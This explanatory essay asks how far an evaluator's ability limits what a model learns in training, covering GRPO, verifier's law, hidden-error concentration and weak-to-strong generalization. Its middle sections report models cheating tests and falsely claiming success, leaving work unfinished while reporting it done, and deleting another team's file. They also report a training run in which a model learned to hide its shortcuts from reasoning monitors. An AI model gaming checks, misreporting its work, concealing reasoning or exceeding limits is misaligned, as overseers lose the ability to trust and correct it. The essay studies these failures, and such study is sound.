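# Learning from delayed or subjective errors: how far an evaluator's ability limits what a model can learn

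## How a model learns from a mistake

A language model improves in training when its better attempts receive higher scores than its worse ones. Arithmetic and computer code are easy to grade because a program can compare the answer with a stored one or run the code. Research plans, business strategies and management decisions are harder to grade. A fault in them may emerge only years later, experienced people may disagree about whether it is a fault, and the grader may not see it.

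Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn when its errors are delayed or subjective. Some hold that training works only as far as somebody can check the result. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* states this position as "verifier's law". Others hold that a model can improve beyond what its grader can detect. Both positions are claims about the same training procedure, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

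### The training loop

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. They usually then train it to copy good answers. Verma (2026) explains in *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on training with small budgets, that even a model that copies perfectly ends up only as good as the source of those answers.

Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of demonstrations. The model writes attempts at a task, and an evaluator gives each one a score, called the reward. The evaluator may be a person, a program, another model or the model being trained. The training program then adjusts the model's weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The adjusted model writes the next batch, and the process repeats. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as producing each possible attempt with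 some probability.

A reward of 0.7 means little in isolation, since it could be the best anyone has managed on a brutal question or a poor showing on an easy one. Older methods trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict what reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper yardstick called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy answers the same question several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If G attempts earn rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

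A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that attempt and a negative one lowers it. Two brakes keep the steps small: the program cuts off the push once a probability has moved by more than a set proportion (commonly about 20 per cent), and it penalises the policy for drifting away from a frozen reference copy.

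This update depends on differences in score within the group. When all the attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even if the evaluator was right about every attempt. Verma describes a first run in which the evaluator recognised every error but the model learned nothing, because it could not yet produce an attempt worth a point and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

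In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia and varied only the reward. One version gave credit only when the answer matched the reference word for word, while two others gave partial credit for overlapping words. The word-for-word reward came last in all three paired comparisons, even when the final test counted only word-for-word matches. The researchers had expected the choice to matter because a strict reward gives most attempts in a group the same zero, and such a group contributes almost nothing to training, no matter how many of its attempts were wrong. They tested a single model, and they cite an earlier study of larger models with the opposite result, where partial credit led the model to stop giving final answers. Still, grading can be accurate without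 being useful for training. Training needs feedback that ranks better attempts above worse ones in a form the update can use.

### Four strategy memos

Suppose the policy writes four memos on whether a furniture maker should open shops abroad. One memo is sound. Another reads just as well but wrongly assumes that local rivals will not change their prices. The other two are plainly bad, since one ignores the question and the other contradicts its own figures. The evaluator gives 1 to each memo it accepts and 0 to each memo it rejects.

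| Memo | Reward if the evaluator misses the flaw | Advantage | Reward if it catches the flaw | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Hidden flaw | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Plainly bad | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Plainly bad | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

If the evaluator misses the flaw, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each accepted memo gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1. If it catches the flaw, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, so the sound memo gets 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. These figures use the population standard deviation, which *PearlVLA* (2026) specifies for a robot-control method with the same formula. The sample standard deviation would give ±0.87 if the evaluator misses the flaw, and +1.5 and −0.5 if it catches it. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that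 some variants, including Dr. GRPO, don't divide by the standard deviation. None of these choices changes which memos go up and which go down.

An evaluator that misses the flaw reinforces the flawed memo as strongly as the sound one, though the policy still moves away from the two bad memos. Once bad memos have become rare, a typical group might hold two sound memos and two flawed ones. If the evaluator accepts all four, each gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of zero, and training can no longer separate the sound memos from the flawed ones.

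An evaluator that cannot name the flaw could still separate flawed memos from sound ones if a faint suspicion led it to reliably mark the flawed ones at 0.9. In the original group, with rewards of 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, this lower mark has little effect. The flawed memo still gets an advantage of about +0.89 because it scores so much higher than the bad ones. In the later group, with rewards of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9, the formula divides by a much smaller spread, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. This also magnifies the evaluator's errors. If flawed memos sound more confident and the evaluator gives confident memos an extra 0.1, the update favours the flawed memos just as strongly.

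Developers already train models on work with no answer key. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the report on a family of models from the French company Mistral, a second language model graded open-ended answers against short lists of criteria, and the reward was the fraction of criteria satisfied. A memo graded this way loses marks for an unexamined assumption only if a criterion covers it. Verma writes that a policy trained by reward is "bounded by what the reward can recognize as good". A steady training score does not rule out gaps in what the reward recognizes. In one of Verma's runs, the score stayed at 0.50 while the share of correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

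### What it can mean to recognise an error

Recognising a mistake can mean several things. The learner may notice it, the evaluator may notice it while grading, it may become apparent long afterwards, or someone may be able to identify the step that caused it. These can happen separately, and the training loop does not need all of them.

A model can learn from a mistake without noticing it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained on mathematics, code and logic problems with two equally weighted rewards, one for correct final answers and one for following the required response format. Nobody graded the reasoning. The model's single-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. During training it began to stop and recheck its work, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in its reasoning. The model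 developed the habit of looking for its own errors through training, so it did not need that habit to start. It did need some correct answers to learn from at first, which its initial accuracy of 15.6 per cent provided.

For the mathematics problems in that experiment, the evaluator was a program that recognised errors only by comparing the final answer with a stored one. It could not have solved the problems, but it did not need to, because someone had already worked out the answers. This is largely why results from mathematics do not transfer easily to strategy. Nobody has an answer key for the furniture maker's question, so the evaluator has to find the flaw by judging the memo.

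Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the AI Security Institute, that in most fields later work corrects mistakes nobody caught at the time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Such a correction changes what people believe, but it changes a model only if somebody turns the outcome into a reward and ties it to the attempt that earned it. The loop as described grades new attempts from the current policy, so a verdict that arrives two years late applies to a policy that training has long since changed.

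The basic method does not identify which step went wrong. In the simpler of the two versions that *DeepSeekMath* describes, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. When the evaluator rejects the flawed memo, the careful market estimate on page one therefore becomes less likely, along with the false assumption on page three. *Demystifying OPD* (2026) lists this among the method's main limitations. The method still works because the updates average out over many attempts. Careful market estimates also appear in memos that succeed, so the updates to them roughly cancel or make them more likely overall, while the updates to the false assumption keep making it less likely.

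The averaging takes many attempts. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million graded attempts. No company has outcomes for that many strategy memos. An explanation of what went wrong would be far more useful for memos than for mathematics, since it could replace many scores.

But good explanations are hard to get. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version in which a separate model scores each step of the reasoning, and a token's advantage depends on the step scores from that point on. DeepSeek dropped step-by-step scoring for R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also found that using a model to judge steps invites reward hacking, in which the policy learns to satisfy the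 grader without doing the task. Training needs a score but can often do without an explanation, though the lack of one matters more when there are fewer scores.

### Why some work is hard to check

A task is hard to check when a competent evaluator often cannot tell, at the time of grading, whether the work is good. That can happen for quite different reasons.

Sometimes a check exists but is too slow or expensive. Rerunning a laboratory experiment may take months, and auditing the financial model behind a merger may take a team of accountants several weeks. The group method adds to the problem, because sixteen attempts at a question require sixteen audits. Still, this is the easiest of these problems to address, because a developer can pay for the checks, check only a sample, or look for a cheaper test.

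Nobody can check today whether a forecast of next year's sales is right. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls a task "ideally verifiable" if some missing piece of context would settle it, after which checking is quick. A forecast fits this category well, since the missing piece is the outcome. The evaluator only has to wait, provided that somebody recorded the forecast precisely enough to score it.

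Waiting does not help when evaluators have different standards. If one director wants growth and another wants safety, the first may score a memo 1 and the second may score the same memo 0. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* treats such disagreement as noise in the reward that more information cannot remove. That description suits a developer who wants one number per memo, but it fits less well if the directors disagree for good reasons, because the average of their scores then represents a standard that neither holds.

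The most difficult tasks are those on which human judgement is consistently wrong in the same direction. The aether theory, for example, had many expert supporters who agreed with one another. If they had graded a model's answers, a developer who checked whether the graders agreed would have found no problem. The rewards would have arrived on time and with little noise, but they would have trained the model to defend a mistaken theory.

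Bowkis and colleagues draw a related distinction between crisp and fuzzy research tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, so success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though they would struggle to write down the rule they use. Others are hard to supervise, which in the paper means that human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a human grader's approval on these tasks is no sign that the work is correct. Their central cases come from AI safety research, but the distinction also applies to other work.

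| | Crisp | Fuzzy, easy to supervise | Fuzzy, hard to supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Prove a stated theorem | Write a clear summary of a paper | Judge what a set of test results implies about a more capable future model |
| Strategy | Compute break-even sales from given costs and prices | Write a memo that answers the question the board asked | Judge how rivals will respond to a new entrant |
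| Management | Draw up a rota that covers every shift within legal hours | Write a courteous, clear message to a colleague | Judge whether a reorganisation will improve a department's work |

The middle category combines two properties that need not occur together. Bowkis and colleagues describe fuzzy tasks as ones where a good output is hard to specify and where reasonable experts may disagree, but nobody disagrees about the bus. The two properties affect training differently. People who share a criterion they cannot state still give consistent rewards, as does a model that has learned to copy their verdicts. When people disagree, the reward depends on who grades the output.

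Whole jobs also span more than one category. The furniture maker's memo contains a break-even calculation, a lot of prose and a guess about rivals' prices, and the evaluator gives all of it a single score. If the evaluator checks the calculation, rates the prose highly and ignores the guess, its score will still look like a judgment of the strategy.

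## The view that learning stops where the evaluator stops seeing errors

This view starts from the example of the four memos, where training could not separate a sound memo from a flawed one with the same score. Some people who start there claim only that models learn fastest where checking is easy, while others claim that training against an imperfect check leaves behind the errors that are hardest to find.

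### Progress where answers can be checked

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that many tasks are easier to check than to do. A Sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Other tasks are harder to check: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei's law is that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions, and the furniture maker's strategy memo falls short on all of them.

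| Condition | What it requires | The furniture maker's memo |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Directors may want different things |
| Fast | A check takes a few seconds | Foreign shops take years to succeed or fail |
| Scalable | Many solutions can be checked at once | The company can follow only one plan |
| Low noise | The check tracks quality closely | Sales also depend on rents, exchange rates and luck |
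| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | Two plausible memos are hard to rank |

Wei's reason is that when the conditions hold, a developer can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of information. Wei also notes that most benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei adds that it would be hard for a benchmark that failed the first four conditions to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because if researchers rarely build tests for work that is hard to check, nobody has a comparable record of how fast models have improved at it.

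People can also make a task easier to verify. Someone who writes an answer key or a good set of test cases does the hard part of the checking in advance. Under Wei's law, the limit on learning therefore moves whenever someone finds a better way to check.

The AI researcher Karpathy takes a similar position in *Verifiability*. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a task was whether a programmer could write down its rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, Karpathy argues, the best predictor is whether the model can practise, which means starting the task afresh, making many attempts and receiving an automatic reward for each. Karpathy expects models to improve rapidly on such tasks, possibly past the best human experts, and tasks such as strategic and creative work to lag. Models can get better at those only by imitation, which Karpathy calls a weaker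 means, or through "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed".

Neither Wei nor Karpathy sets a hard limit. Wei's law says that ease of training is proportional to verifiability, so a task that is half as verifiable should be harder to train for but not impossible. Karpathy allows that generalisation might help, though without much confidence. The claim that a weak evaluator does active harm needs a further argument.

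### How training concentrates the errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues supply that argument, and its steps apply to any work that a person grades by judgement:

1. Training on human feedback pushes a model towards work that looks correct to the people grading it.
2. On hard-to-supervise tasks, work can look correct without being correct.
3. Training removes the errors that graders notice, because those errors cost reward.
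4. The errors that remain therefore resemble the ones that people do not spot, and later human reviewers are likely to miss them too.

Suppose 50 of every 100 memos the policy writes are sound, 40 have an obvious flaw and 10 have a hidden one. The evaluator accepts every sound memo and rejects 90 per cent of those with an obvious flaw, but only 10 per cent of those with a hidden flaw. After each round, the developer trains the policy to reproduce the mix of memos the evaluator accepted.

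| | Sound | Obvious flaw | Hidden flaw | Share of flawed memos the evaluator catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 74% |
| After one round | 79% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| After two rounds | 85% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

Training has cut the policy's flawed memos from 50 in 100 to about 15. But the evaluator used to catch three flawed memos in four and now catches one in seven, so it still misses about 13 in every 100 memos, the same as before training. A manager who judged the policy by its rejection rate would conclude that the problem had almost gone away.

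Memos with hidden flaws became a slightly larger share of the total because memos with obvious flaws became rarer, but they did not displace sound memos. Even if the evaluator caught none of the hidden flaws, the share of memos with them would level off at about 17 in 100, which keeps the original ratio of one such memo to five sound ones. Training can make the policy worse only if flawed memos have some advantage over sound ones.

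A forum curator names one candidate in the discussion under *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay about recent models. The curator argues that when a grader cannot distinguish looking successful from being successful, training rewards both equally, and that looking successful is in some sense easier. That advantage could affect the reward for the memos. A serious attempt to model how rivals will set their prices may go visibly wrong half the time, and the evaluator rejects it when it does. A memo that skips the question with one confident sentence never goes visibly wrong. If the evaluator does not notice the omission, the evasive memo earns 1 every time and the serious one earns 0.5 on average, so training teaches the policy to evade the question.

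Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also make mistakes and also write for approval. They give several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch:

- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to look.
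- **Shared mistakes.** Copies of a model have the same weights and training data. Ten papers that seem to confirm one another may all rest on one wrong assumption.
- **Volume.** Agents produce more work than people do, and reviewers in a hurry miss more.
- **Arguments beyond the reviewer.** Some future results may depend on concepts that no human can follow.

Only the concentration argument depends on training against a flawed evaluator. The other arguments would apply even to a model that nobody had trained for approval, so they would still apply if the rewards were better.

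Bowkis and colleagues argue for this view but do not test it with an experiment. They cite figures from developers' reports on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that models produce work that looks finished when it is not, but they don't show that reviewers miss it, because an evaluator needs no judgement to know that a report of success on an impossible task is false. Bowkis and colleagues also write that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

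### One practitioner's experience

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, written in April 2026 by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how such errors look in daily work. Greenblatt mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts, especially where a reader could not immediately see whether the work was complete.

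One task was to change how a codebase scheduled its operations. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed.

Greenblatt also had other copies of the model review the work, as a developer does when one model grades another in training. The reviews helped on simpler cases. On harder ones, the reviewers sometimes wrongly concluded from the write-ups that the work was done, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Their ratings could reflect real progress surprisingly poorly, partly because the runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. Using such ratings as rewards would push the policy in the wrong direction. The reviewers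 also seemed to judge less well when the system doing the work had used regular reviews to decide what to do next, as one would expect from the concentration argument.

An evaluator can find some of the errors it would otherwise miss by asking better questions, which fits the view less well. When Greenblatt asked the model directly whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. Checks that Greenblatt designed for particular problems fixed about 80 per cent of one problem and about half of a related one, but they slowed the work down. Greenblatt thinks a general-purpose version would have worked less well.

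This is one person's experience, and Greenblatt says the usage was unusual because the tasks were very hard, often outside ordinary programming, and the agents ran for long periods on their own. Greenblatt expects people who work closely with a model on standard programming to see these failures much less. The essay's explanation, that training rewarded the models for skipping parts where they might visibly fail, is an outsider's guess, and some of the failures may simply reflect a lack of ability. According to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which introduces a way to measure such training pressures, discussion of why a trait becomes more common in training still relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

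Greenblatt estimated about a 70 per cent chance that these behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 per cent chance that they would be virtually eliminated. Those forecasts cover work about as hard to check as Greenblatt's own. Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can help.

In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI lab who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" objected to the essay's mood but did not dispute its observations. After reading the essay, the employee found the behaviour more common than expected and admitted to probably having underrated its importance. But the employee argued that the models follow learned habits rather than scheme, that they generally admit mistakes when asked, and that this kind of fault is easier to detect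 and measure than the kinds researchers had feared. Greenblatt agreed with much of this. Another commenter reported that Opus 4.7, released a few days after the essay, was better at finishing whole tasks.

Tests from December 2026 suggest that the more visible forms of cheating can become rare. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from the safety firm Gray Swan, which ran models through 25 scenarios in which an agent could fool the scoring or overstep a limit. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic models. The testers knew what counted as cheating in each scenario, so a low rate is encouraging for faults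 that somebody knows how to recognise, but it is little evidence about faults that are harder to recognise, such as a wrong assumption in a strategy memo.

### A penalty that changed what the model mentioned

Greenblatt could only infer what training had rewarded, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which the pressure was known. The run, which was separate from any production model, put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Developers often read this reasoning to check whether a model has solved a task or taken a shortcut that fools the grader.

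*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that, over the run, terms associated with such shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. An evaluator that relied on the model's own account would have reported a large improvement.

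In a similar Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the stronger claim, because the visible sign of the error faded while the error itself did not. But it comes from a single small run that Google analysed after the fact. Even at the end of the run where mentions dropped, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Leaving out a confession is also probably easier to learn than writing a flawed analysis that an expert would accept.

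### The skill to do a task and the skill to judge it

Kruger and Dunning (1999) studied a human version of this problem in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*. They argued that a person needs the same knowledge to write a grammatical sentence as to recognise one, so someone who lacks it will make mistakes and fail to notice them. Kruger and Dunning tested Cornell University students on humour, logic and grammar, and asked how they thought they had done compared with their peers. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average and placed themselves at the 62nd.

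One of Kruger and Dunning's experiments resembles an evaluator's task. Some weeks after the grammar test, they asked students from the top and bottom quarters to grade five tests that other students had completed. The weak students did not lower their opinion of their own work after seeing better work, while the strong students, who had underrated themselves, raised theirs. The weak students also graded less accurately. Their marks correlated with the true scores at 0.37 on average, against 0.66 for the strong students.

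Statisticians and other psychologists have disputed the main result. Part of it is built into the method, because the bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12th percentile. If every student had guessed "62nd" regardless of their score, the bottom quarter would have overrated itself by 50 points and the top quarter underrated itself by about 25. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?*, added that test scores contain luck, so the bottom group includes people who had a bad day and whose self-estimates were more reasonable than they look. They attributed the pattern mainly to this effect and to a general tendency to think oneself above average. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact*, compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test results, using methods that avoid the statistical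 problem, and found little sign that low scorers judged themselves less accurately. However, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A Rational Model of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, analysed large samples on grammar and logic and concluded that low performers are worse at telling whether their own answers are right.

These objections concern what people believe about themselves. The difference in grading matters more for training and does not depend on anyone's self-estimate, although it comes from only 36 students. It supports the view only in part, because the weak graders did worse but their correlation of 0.37 is still well above zero. Over many attempts, rewards from such a grader would still tend to favour better grammar, as long as the grader's mistakes were not all in the same direction.

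Wei's examples also show a limit to the parallel. Someone who cannot solve a Sudoku can still check a solution, so doing and judging do not always require the same skills. The skills overlap heavily in grammar and probably in strategy too, where spotting a bad assumption about rivals takes much the same understanding of the market as avoiding one.

In their last experiment, Kruger and Dunning gave some students a short lesson in logic. Afterwards, the weak students were better at spotting which of their earlier answers were wrong. They could learn without first recognising their errors because whoever wrote the lesson had already recognised them.

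### Learners that surpass their teachers

Pupils often surpass their teachers, and anyone who holds this view has to explain how. Many cases are easy to explain because the teacher can recognise a better attempt despite being worse at the task, which is the asymmetry Wei describes. A diving coach can tell a good dive from a bad one without being able to perform either. A chess program can become stronger than every human with an evaluator that only applies the rules, since the rules determine who won.

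If a learner's only feedback came from an evaluator that made real mistakes about the task, it would be much harder to explain how the learner came to make fewer mistakes than the evaluator. Generalisation could in principle make this possible, if the learner picked up a rule from the cases the evaluator marked correctly and applied it to the cases the evaluator got wrong. Bowkis and colleagues treat generalisation from easier tasks as one of the two leading candidates for training models on work that people judge badly, but they object that a developer who cannot evaluate the real task cannot directly measure whether the generalisation worked.

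That objection concerns whether we can tell that a model has surpassed its evaluator, and it leaves open whether a model can. Researchers can separate the two questions with tasks that are easy for an expert to judge but hard for a novice. Bowkis and colleagues recommend such tasks for experiments of this kind. The novice supplies the rewards, and researchers use the expert's verdicts only after training. If the model then agrees with the expert more often than the novice does, it has learned something its evaluator could not see.

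## The view that learning can go beyond what the evaluator sees

Researchers have run experiments of this kind since 2023, usually with a small model as the novice and a withheld answer key as the expert. The results are relevant to two claims that people often treat as one.

One claim is that a model can learn to avoid an error that nobody recognises. Selecting by outcome can produce good work that nobody understands, as when farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes. A model can also imitate expert examples without anyone grading its attempts. Skill gained on tasks with an answer key may carry over to tasks without one, and a strong student may come to outperform a weak teacher.

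The other claim is that something must recognise the error, but that its ability to do so improves as models do. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, mistakes that nobody could see at the time become clear later, and a check that was useless on earlier attempts can become useful as the attempts improve.

If the first claim is right, the furniture maker could train a good strategist with graders who know little about strategy, but if only the second is right, it needs graders who keep getting better.

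### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves. They put a small model in the place of the people:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers. This weak teacher then labelled new examples, with some mistakes.
2. They trained a large model, the strong student, on the teacher's labels alone.
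3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, the best the student could have done with perfect labels.

The student copies labels and receives no reward, so the experiment covers only part of the training loop. It tests whether a learner can become a better judge than whoever marked its examples. The measure is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

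PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the task is to judge whether a strategy memo is sound. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling model 90 per cent, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and negative if it does worse.

The students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different margins. Across 22 sets of language questions, the largest student recovered about a quarter of the gap when trained by the smallest teacher. That rose to nearly 80 per cent when Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest teachers and more than 40 per cent when the teacher was nearly as large as the student.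 Of the three tasks, predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer is the closest to grading memos, and it had the worst results, with students usually recovering about 10 per cent of the gap.

The basic effect also appears in newer models. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a teacher of half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and a student of eight billion. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, but most of the group's attempts to increase the gain failed.

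### Why scattered errors disappear and regular ones stay

A student fits a general rule to thousands of labels. If the teacher mislabels 20 memos in every 100 at random, nothing in a memo predicts whether its label is wrong, so the rule that best fits the labels is still the correct rule. If the teacher instead accepts every memo that sounds confident, confidence predicts the label, and the student can fit the labels better by learning to accept confident memos than by learning the correct rule.

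Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions with simple classifiers, using three sets of labels. The first came from a teacher that used only some of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. The student barely improved on this teacher. For the second set, they randomly flipped correct labels until the accuracy matched the first teacher's, and the student was far more accurate than its labels. For the third, they added random flips to the first teacher's labels. The student came close to that teacher's original accuracy, which means it had removed the random errors and kept the teacher's systematic ones.

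In a more extreme test, they wrote the teacher's verdict into each question, so that copying it took no effort. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

The student's prior knowledge also matters. EleutherAI suggests thinking of the labels as evidence. They are stronger evidence for how the teacher labels than for the truth, since the teacher produced them. But a large model has already encountered the true concept in its earlier training and starts out biased towards it. With enough labels, the evidence can outweigh that bias. Burns and colleagues found that when the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data.

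On this account, the weak teacher draws out knowledge the student already has. A model trained on thousands of business histories may well have learned that rivals respond to a new entrant's prices, and rough labels might then be enough to make it apply that knowledge when judging memos. The labels could not supply facts about the furniture trade that were missing from its training data.

Burns and colleagues say their results may be too optimistic, partly because their students' training text probably contained many similar questions with good answers. They partly addressed this concern with an image experiment in which the student had not previously trained on any labels. The teacher scored 56.6 per cent, the student 64.2 and the ceiling model 74.9, giving a PGR of about 0.42.

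The other reason, which is harder to answer, is that large models have much more practice at imitating people than at imitating small models. A model trained on what directors write about the memos they like could easily learn a director's regular mistakes. If so, human graders may be worse teachers, relative to their accuracy, than the small models in these experiments.

### Unfamiliar work, filtered labels and the choice of teacher

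The teachers in the original experiments labelled the same sort of material that they had trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, instead had a teacher trained on ordinary photographs label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than the teacher. On three collections of real images, which differed from the teacher's training images in camera location, hospital or period, the average PGR was only 0.018.

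Their remedy uses several teachers. The student starts with the examples on which all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher as training continues. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, even though it had no correct answers to check them against. With three teachers the average PGR rose to 0.16, a large relative gain, but average accuracy was still 51.5 per cent, compared with 81.2 per cent for training on correct labels. A furniture maker entering a new country would face the same difficulty, since its graders know the home market.

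Another approach is to discard the labels most likely to be wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used questions with known answers to train a small network to predict from a weak teacher's internal activity whether the teacher's answer was correct. The network then scored the teacher's labels on new questions, and the student trained only on the labels with the highest scores.

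In one multiple-choice test, a student trained by a teacher that scored 52.6 per cent scored 87.1, against 87.0 for a student trained on correct answers. The student had scored 79.4 before this training, so most of its ability did not come from the teacher. In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used each student as the teacher of the next, larger one. The last student solved 48.2 per cent of puzzles, while the same model trained on the official solutions solved 40.0 per cent. The filter favoured easier puzzles, which seems to have helped the smaller students. A chess engine also often rated the teacher's supposedly wrong moves above the official ones.

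These results nearly close the gap, but the filter had to learn from correct answers to similar questions, so somebody still had to recognise errors on a related task. The filter also worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess.

The most accurate teacher is not always the best one. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, divide a teacher's error into a part that the student inherits, I, and a part that the student filters out because it cannot represent it, F. Let A be the error that the student would have even with perfect labels. In the simplest case they consider:

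teacher's error = I + F

student's error = I + A

The student therefore beats the teacher only when F is larger than A. In one of their examples, the teachers' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen if A were 2 and the teacher's error had a part of size 1 and a part of size 4. The student's error would be 3 if the student inherited the small part and 6 if it inherited the large one.

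A director whose moods follow no pattern might therefore teach better than a more accurate one who always favours expansion. The mathematics covers only students that respond to labels in a simple linear way, and the experiments use synthetic data. Li and Cai leave open how often the effect matters in practice.

*Weak-to-strong* training can also avoid treating the teacher's answers as the goal. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that training a student to match its teacher's choice of words makes the teacher, or something derived from it, the student's target. The paper proposes rescaling the student's own updates using the direction in which the weak model changed as it improved.

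### Learning from experts without a grader

Expert examples can also be used to train a model when no one can grade each attempt. The simplest method is to have the model copy them. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) instead derived rewards from the examples, using a method called RARO.

One model acts as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic receives that answer alongside an expert's answer to the same question, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward for picking the expert's answer, and the policy gets one when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. Both get some reward for a tie. As the critic gets better at spotting differences between the answers, the policy has to write answers more like the expert's.

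| Task | Model size | Copying expert answers | RARO | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown: combine four numbers to make 24 | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath: varied mathematics problems | 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry: share of wins against the expert's poem | 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | No checker exists |

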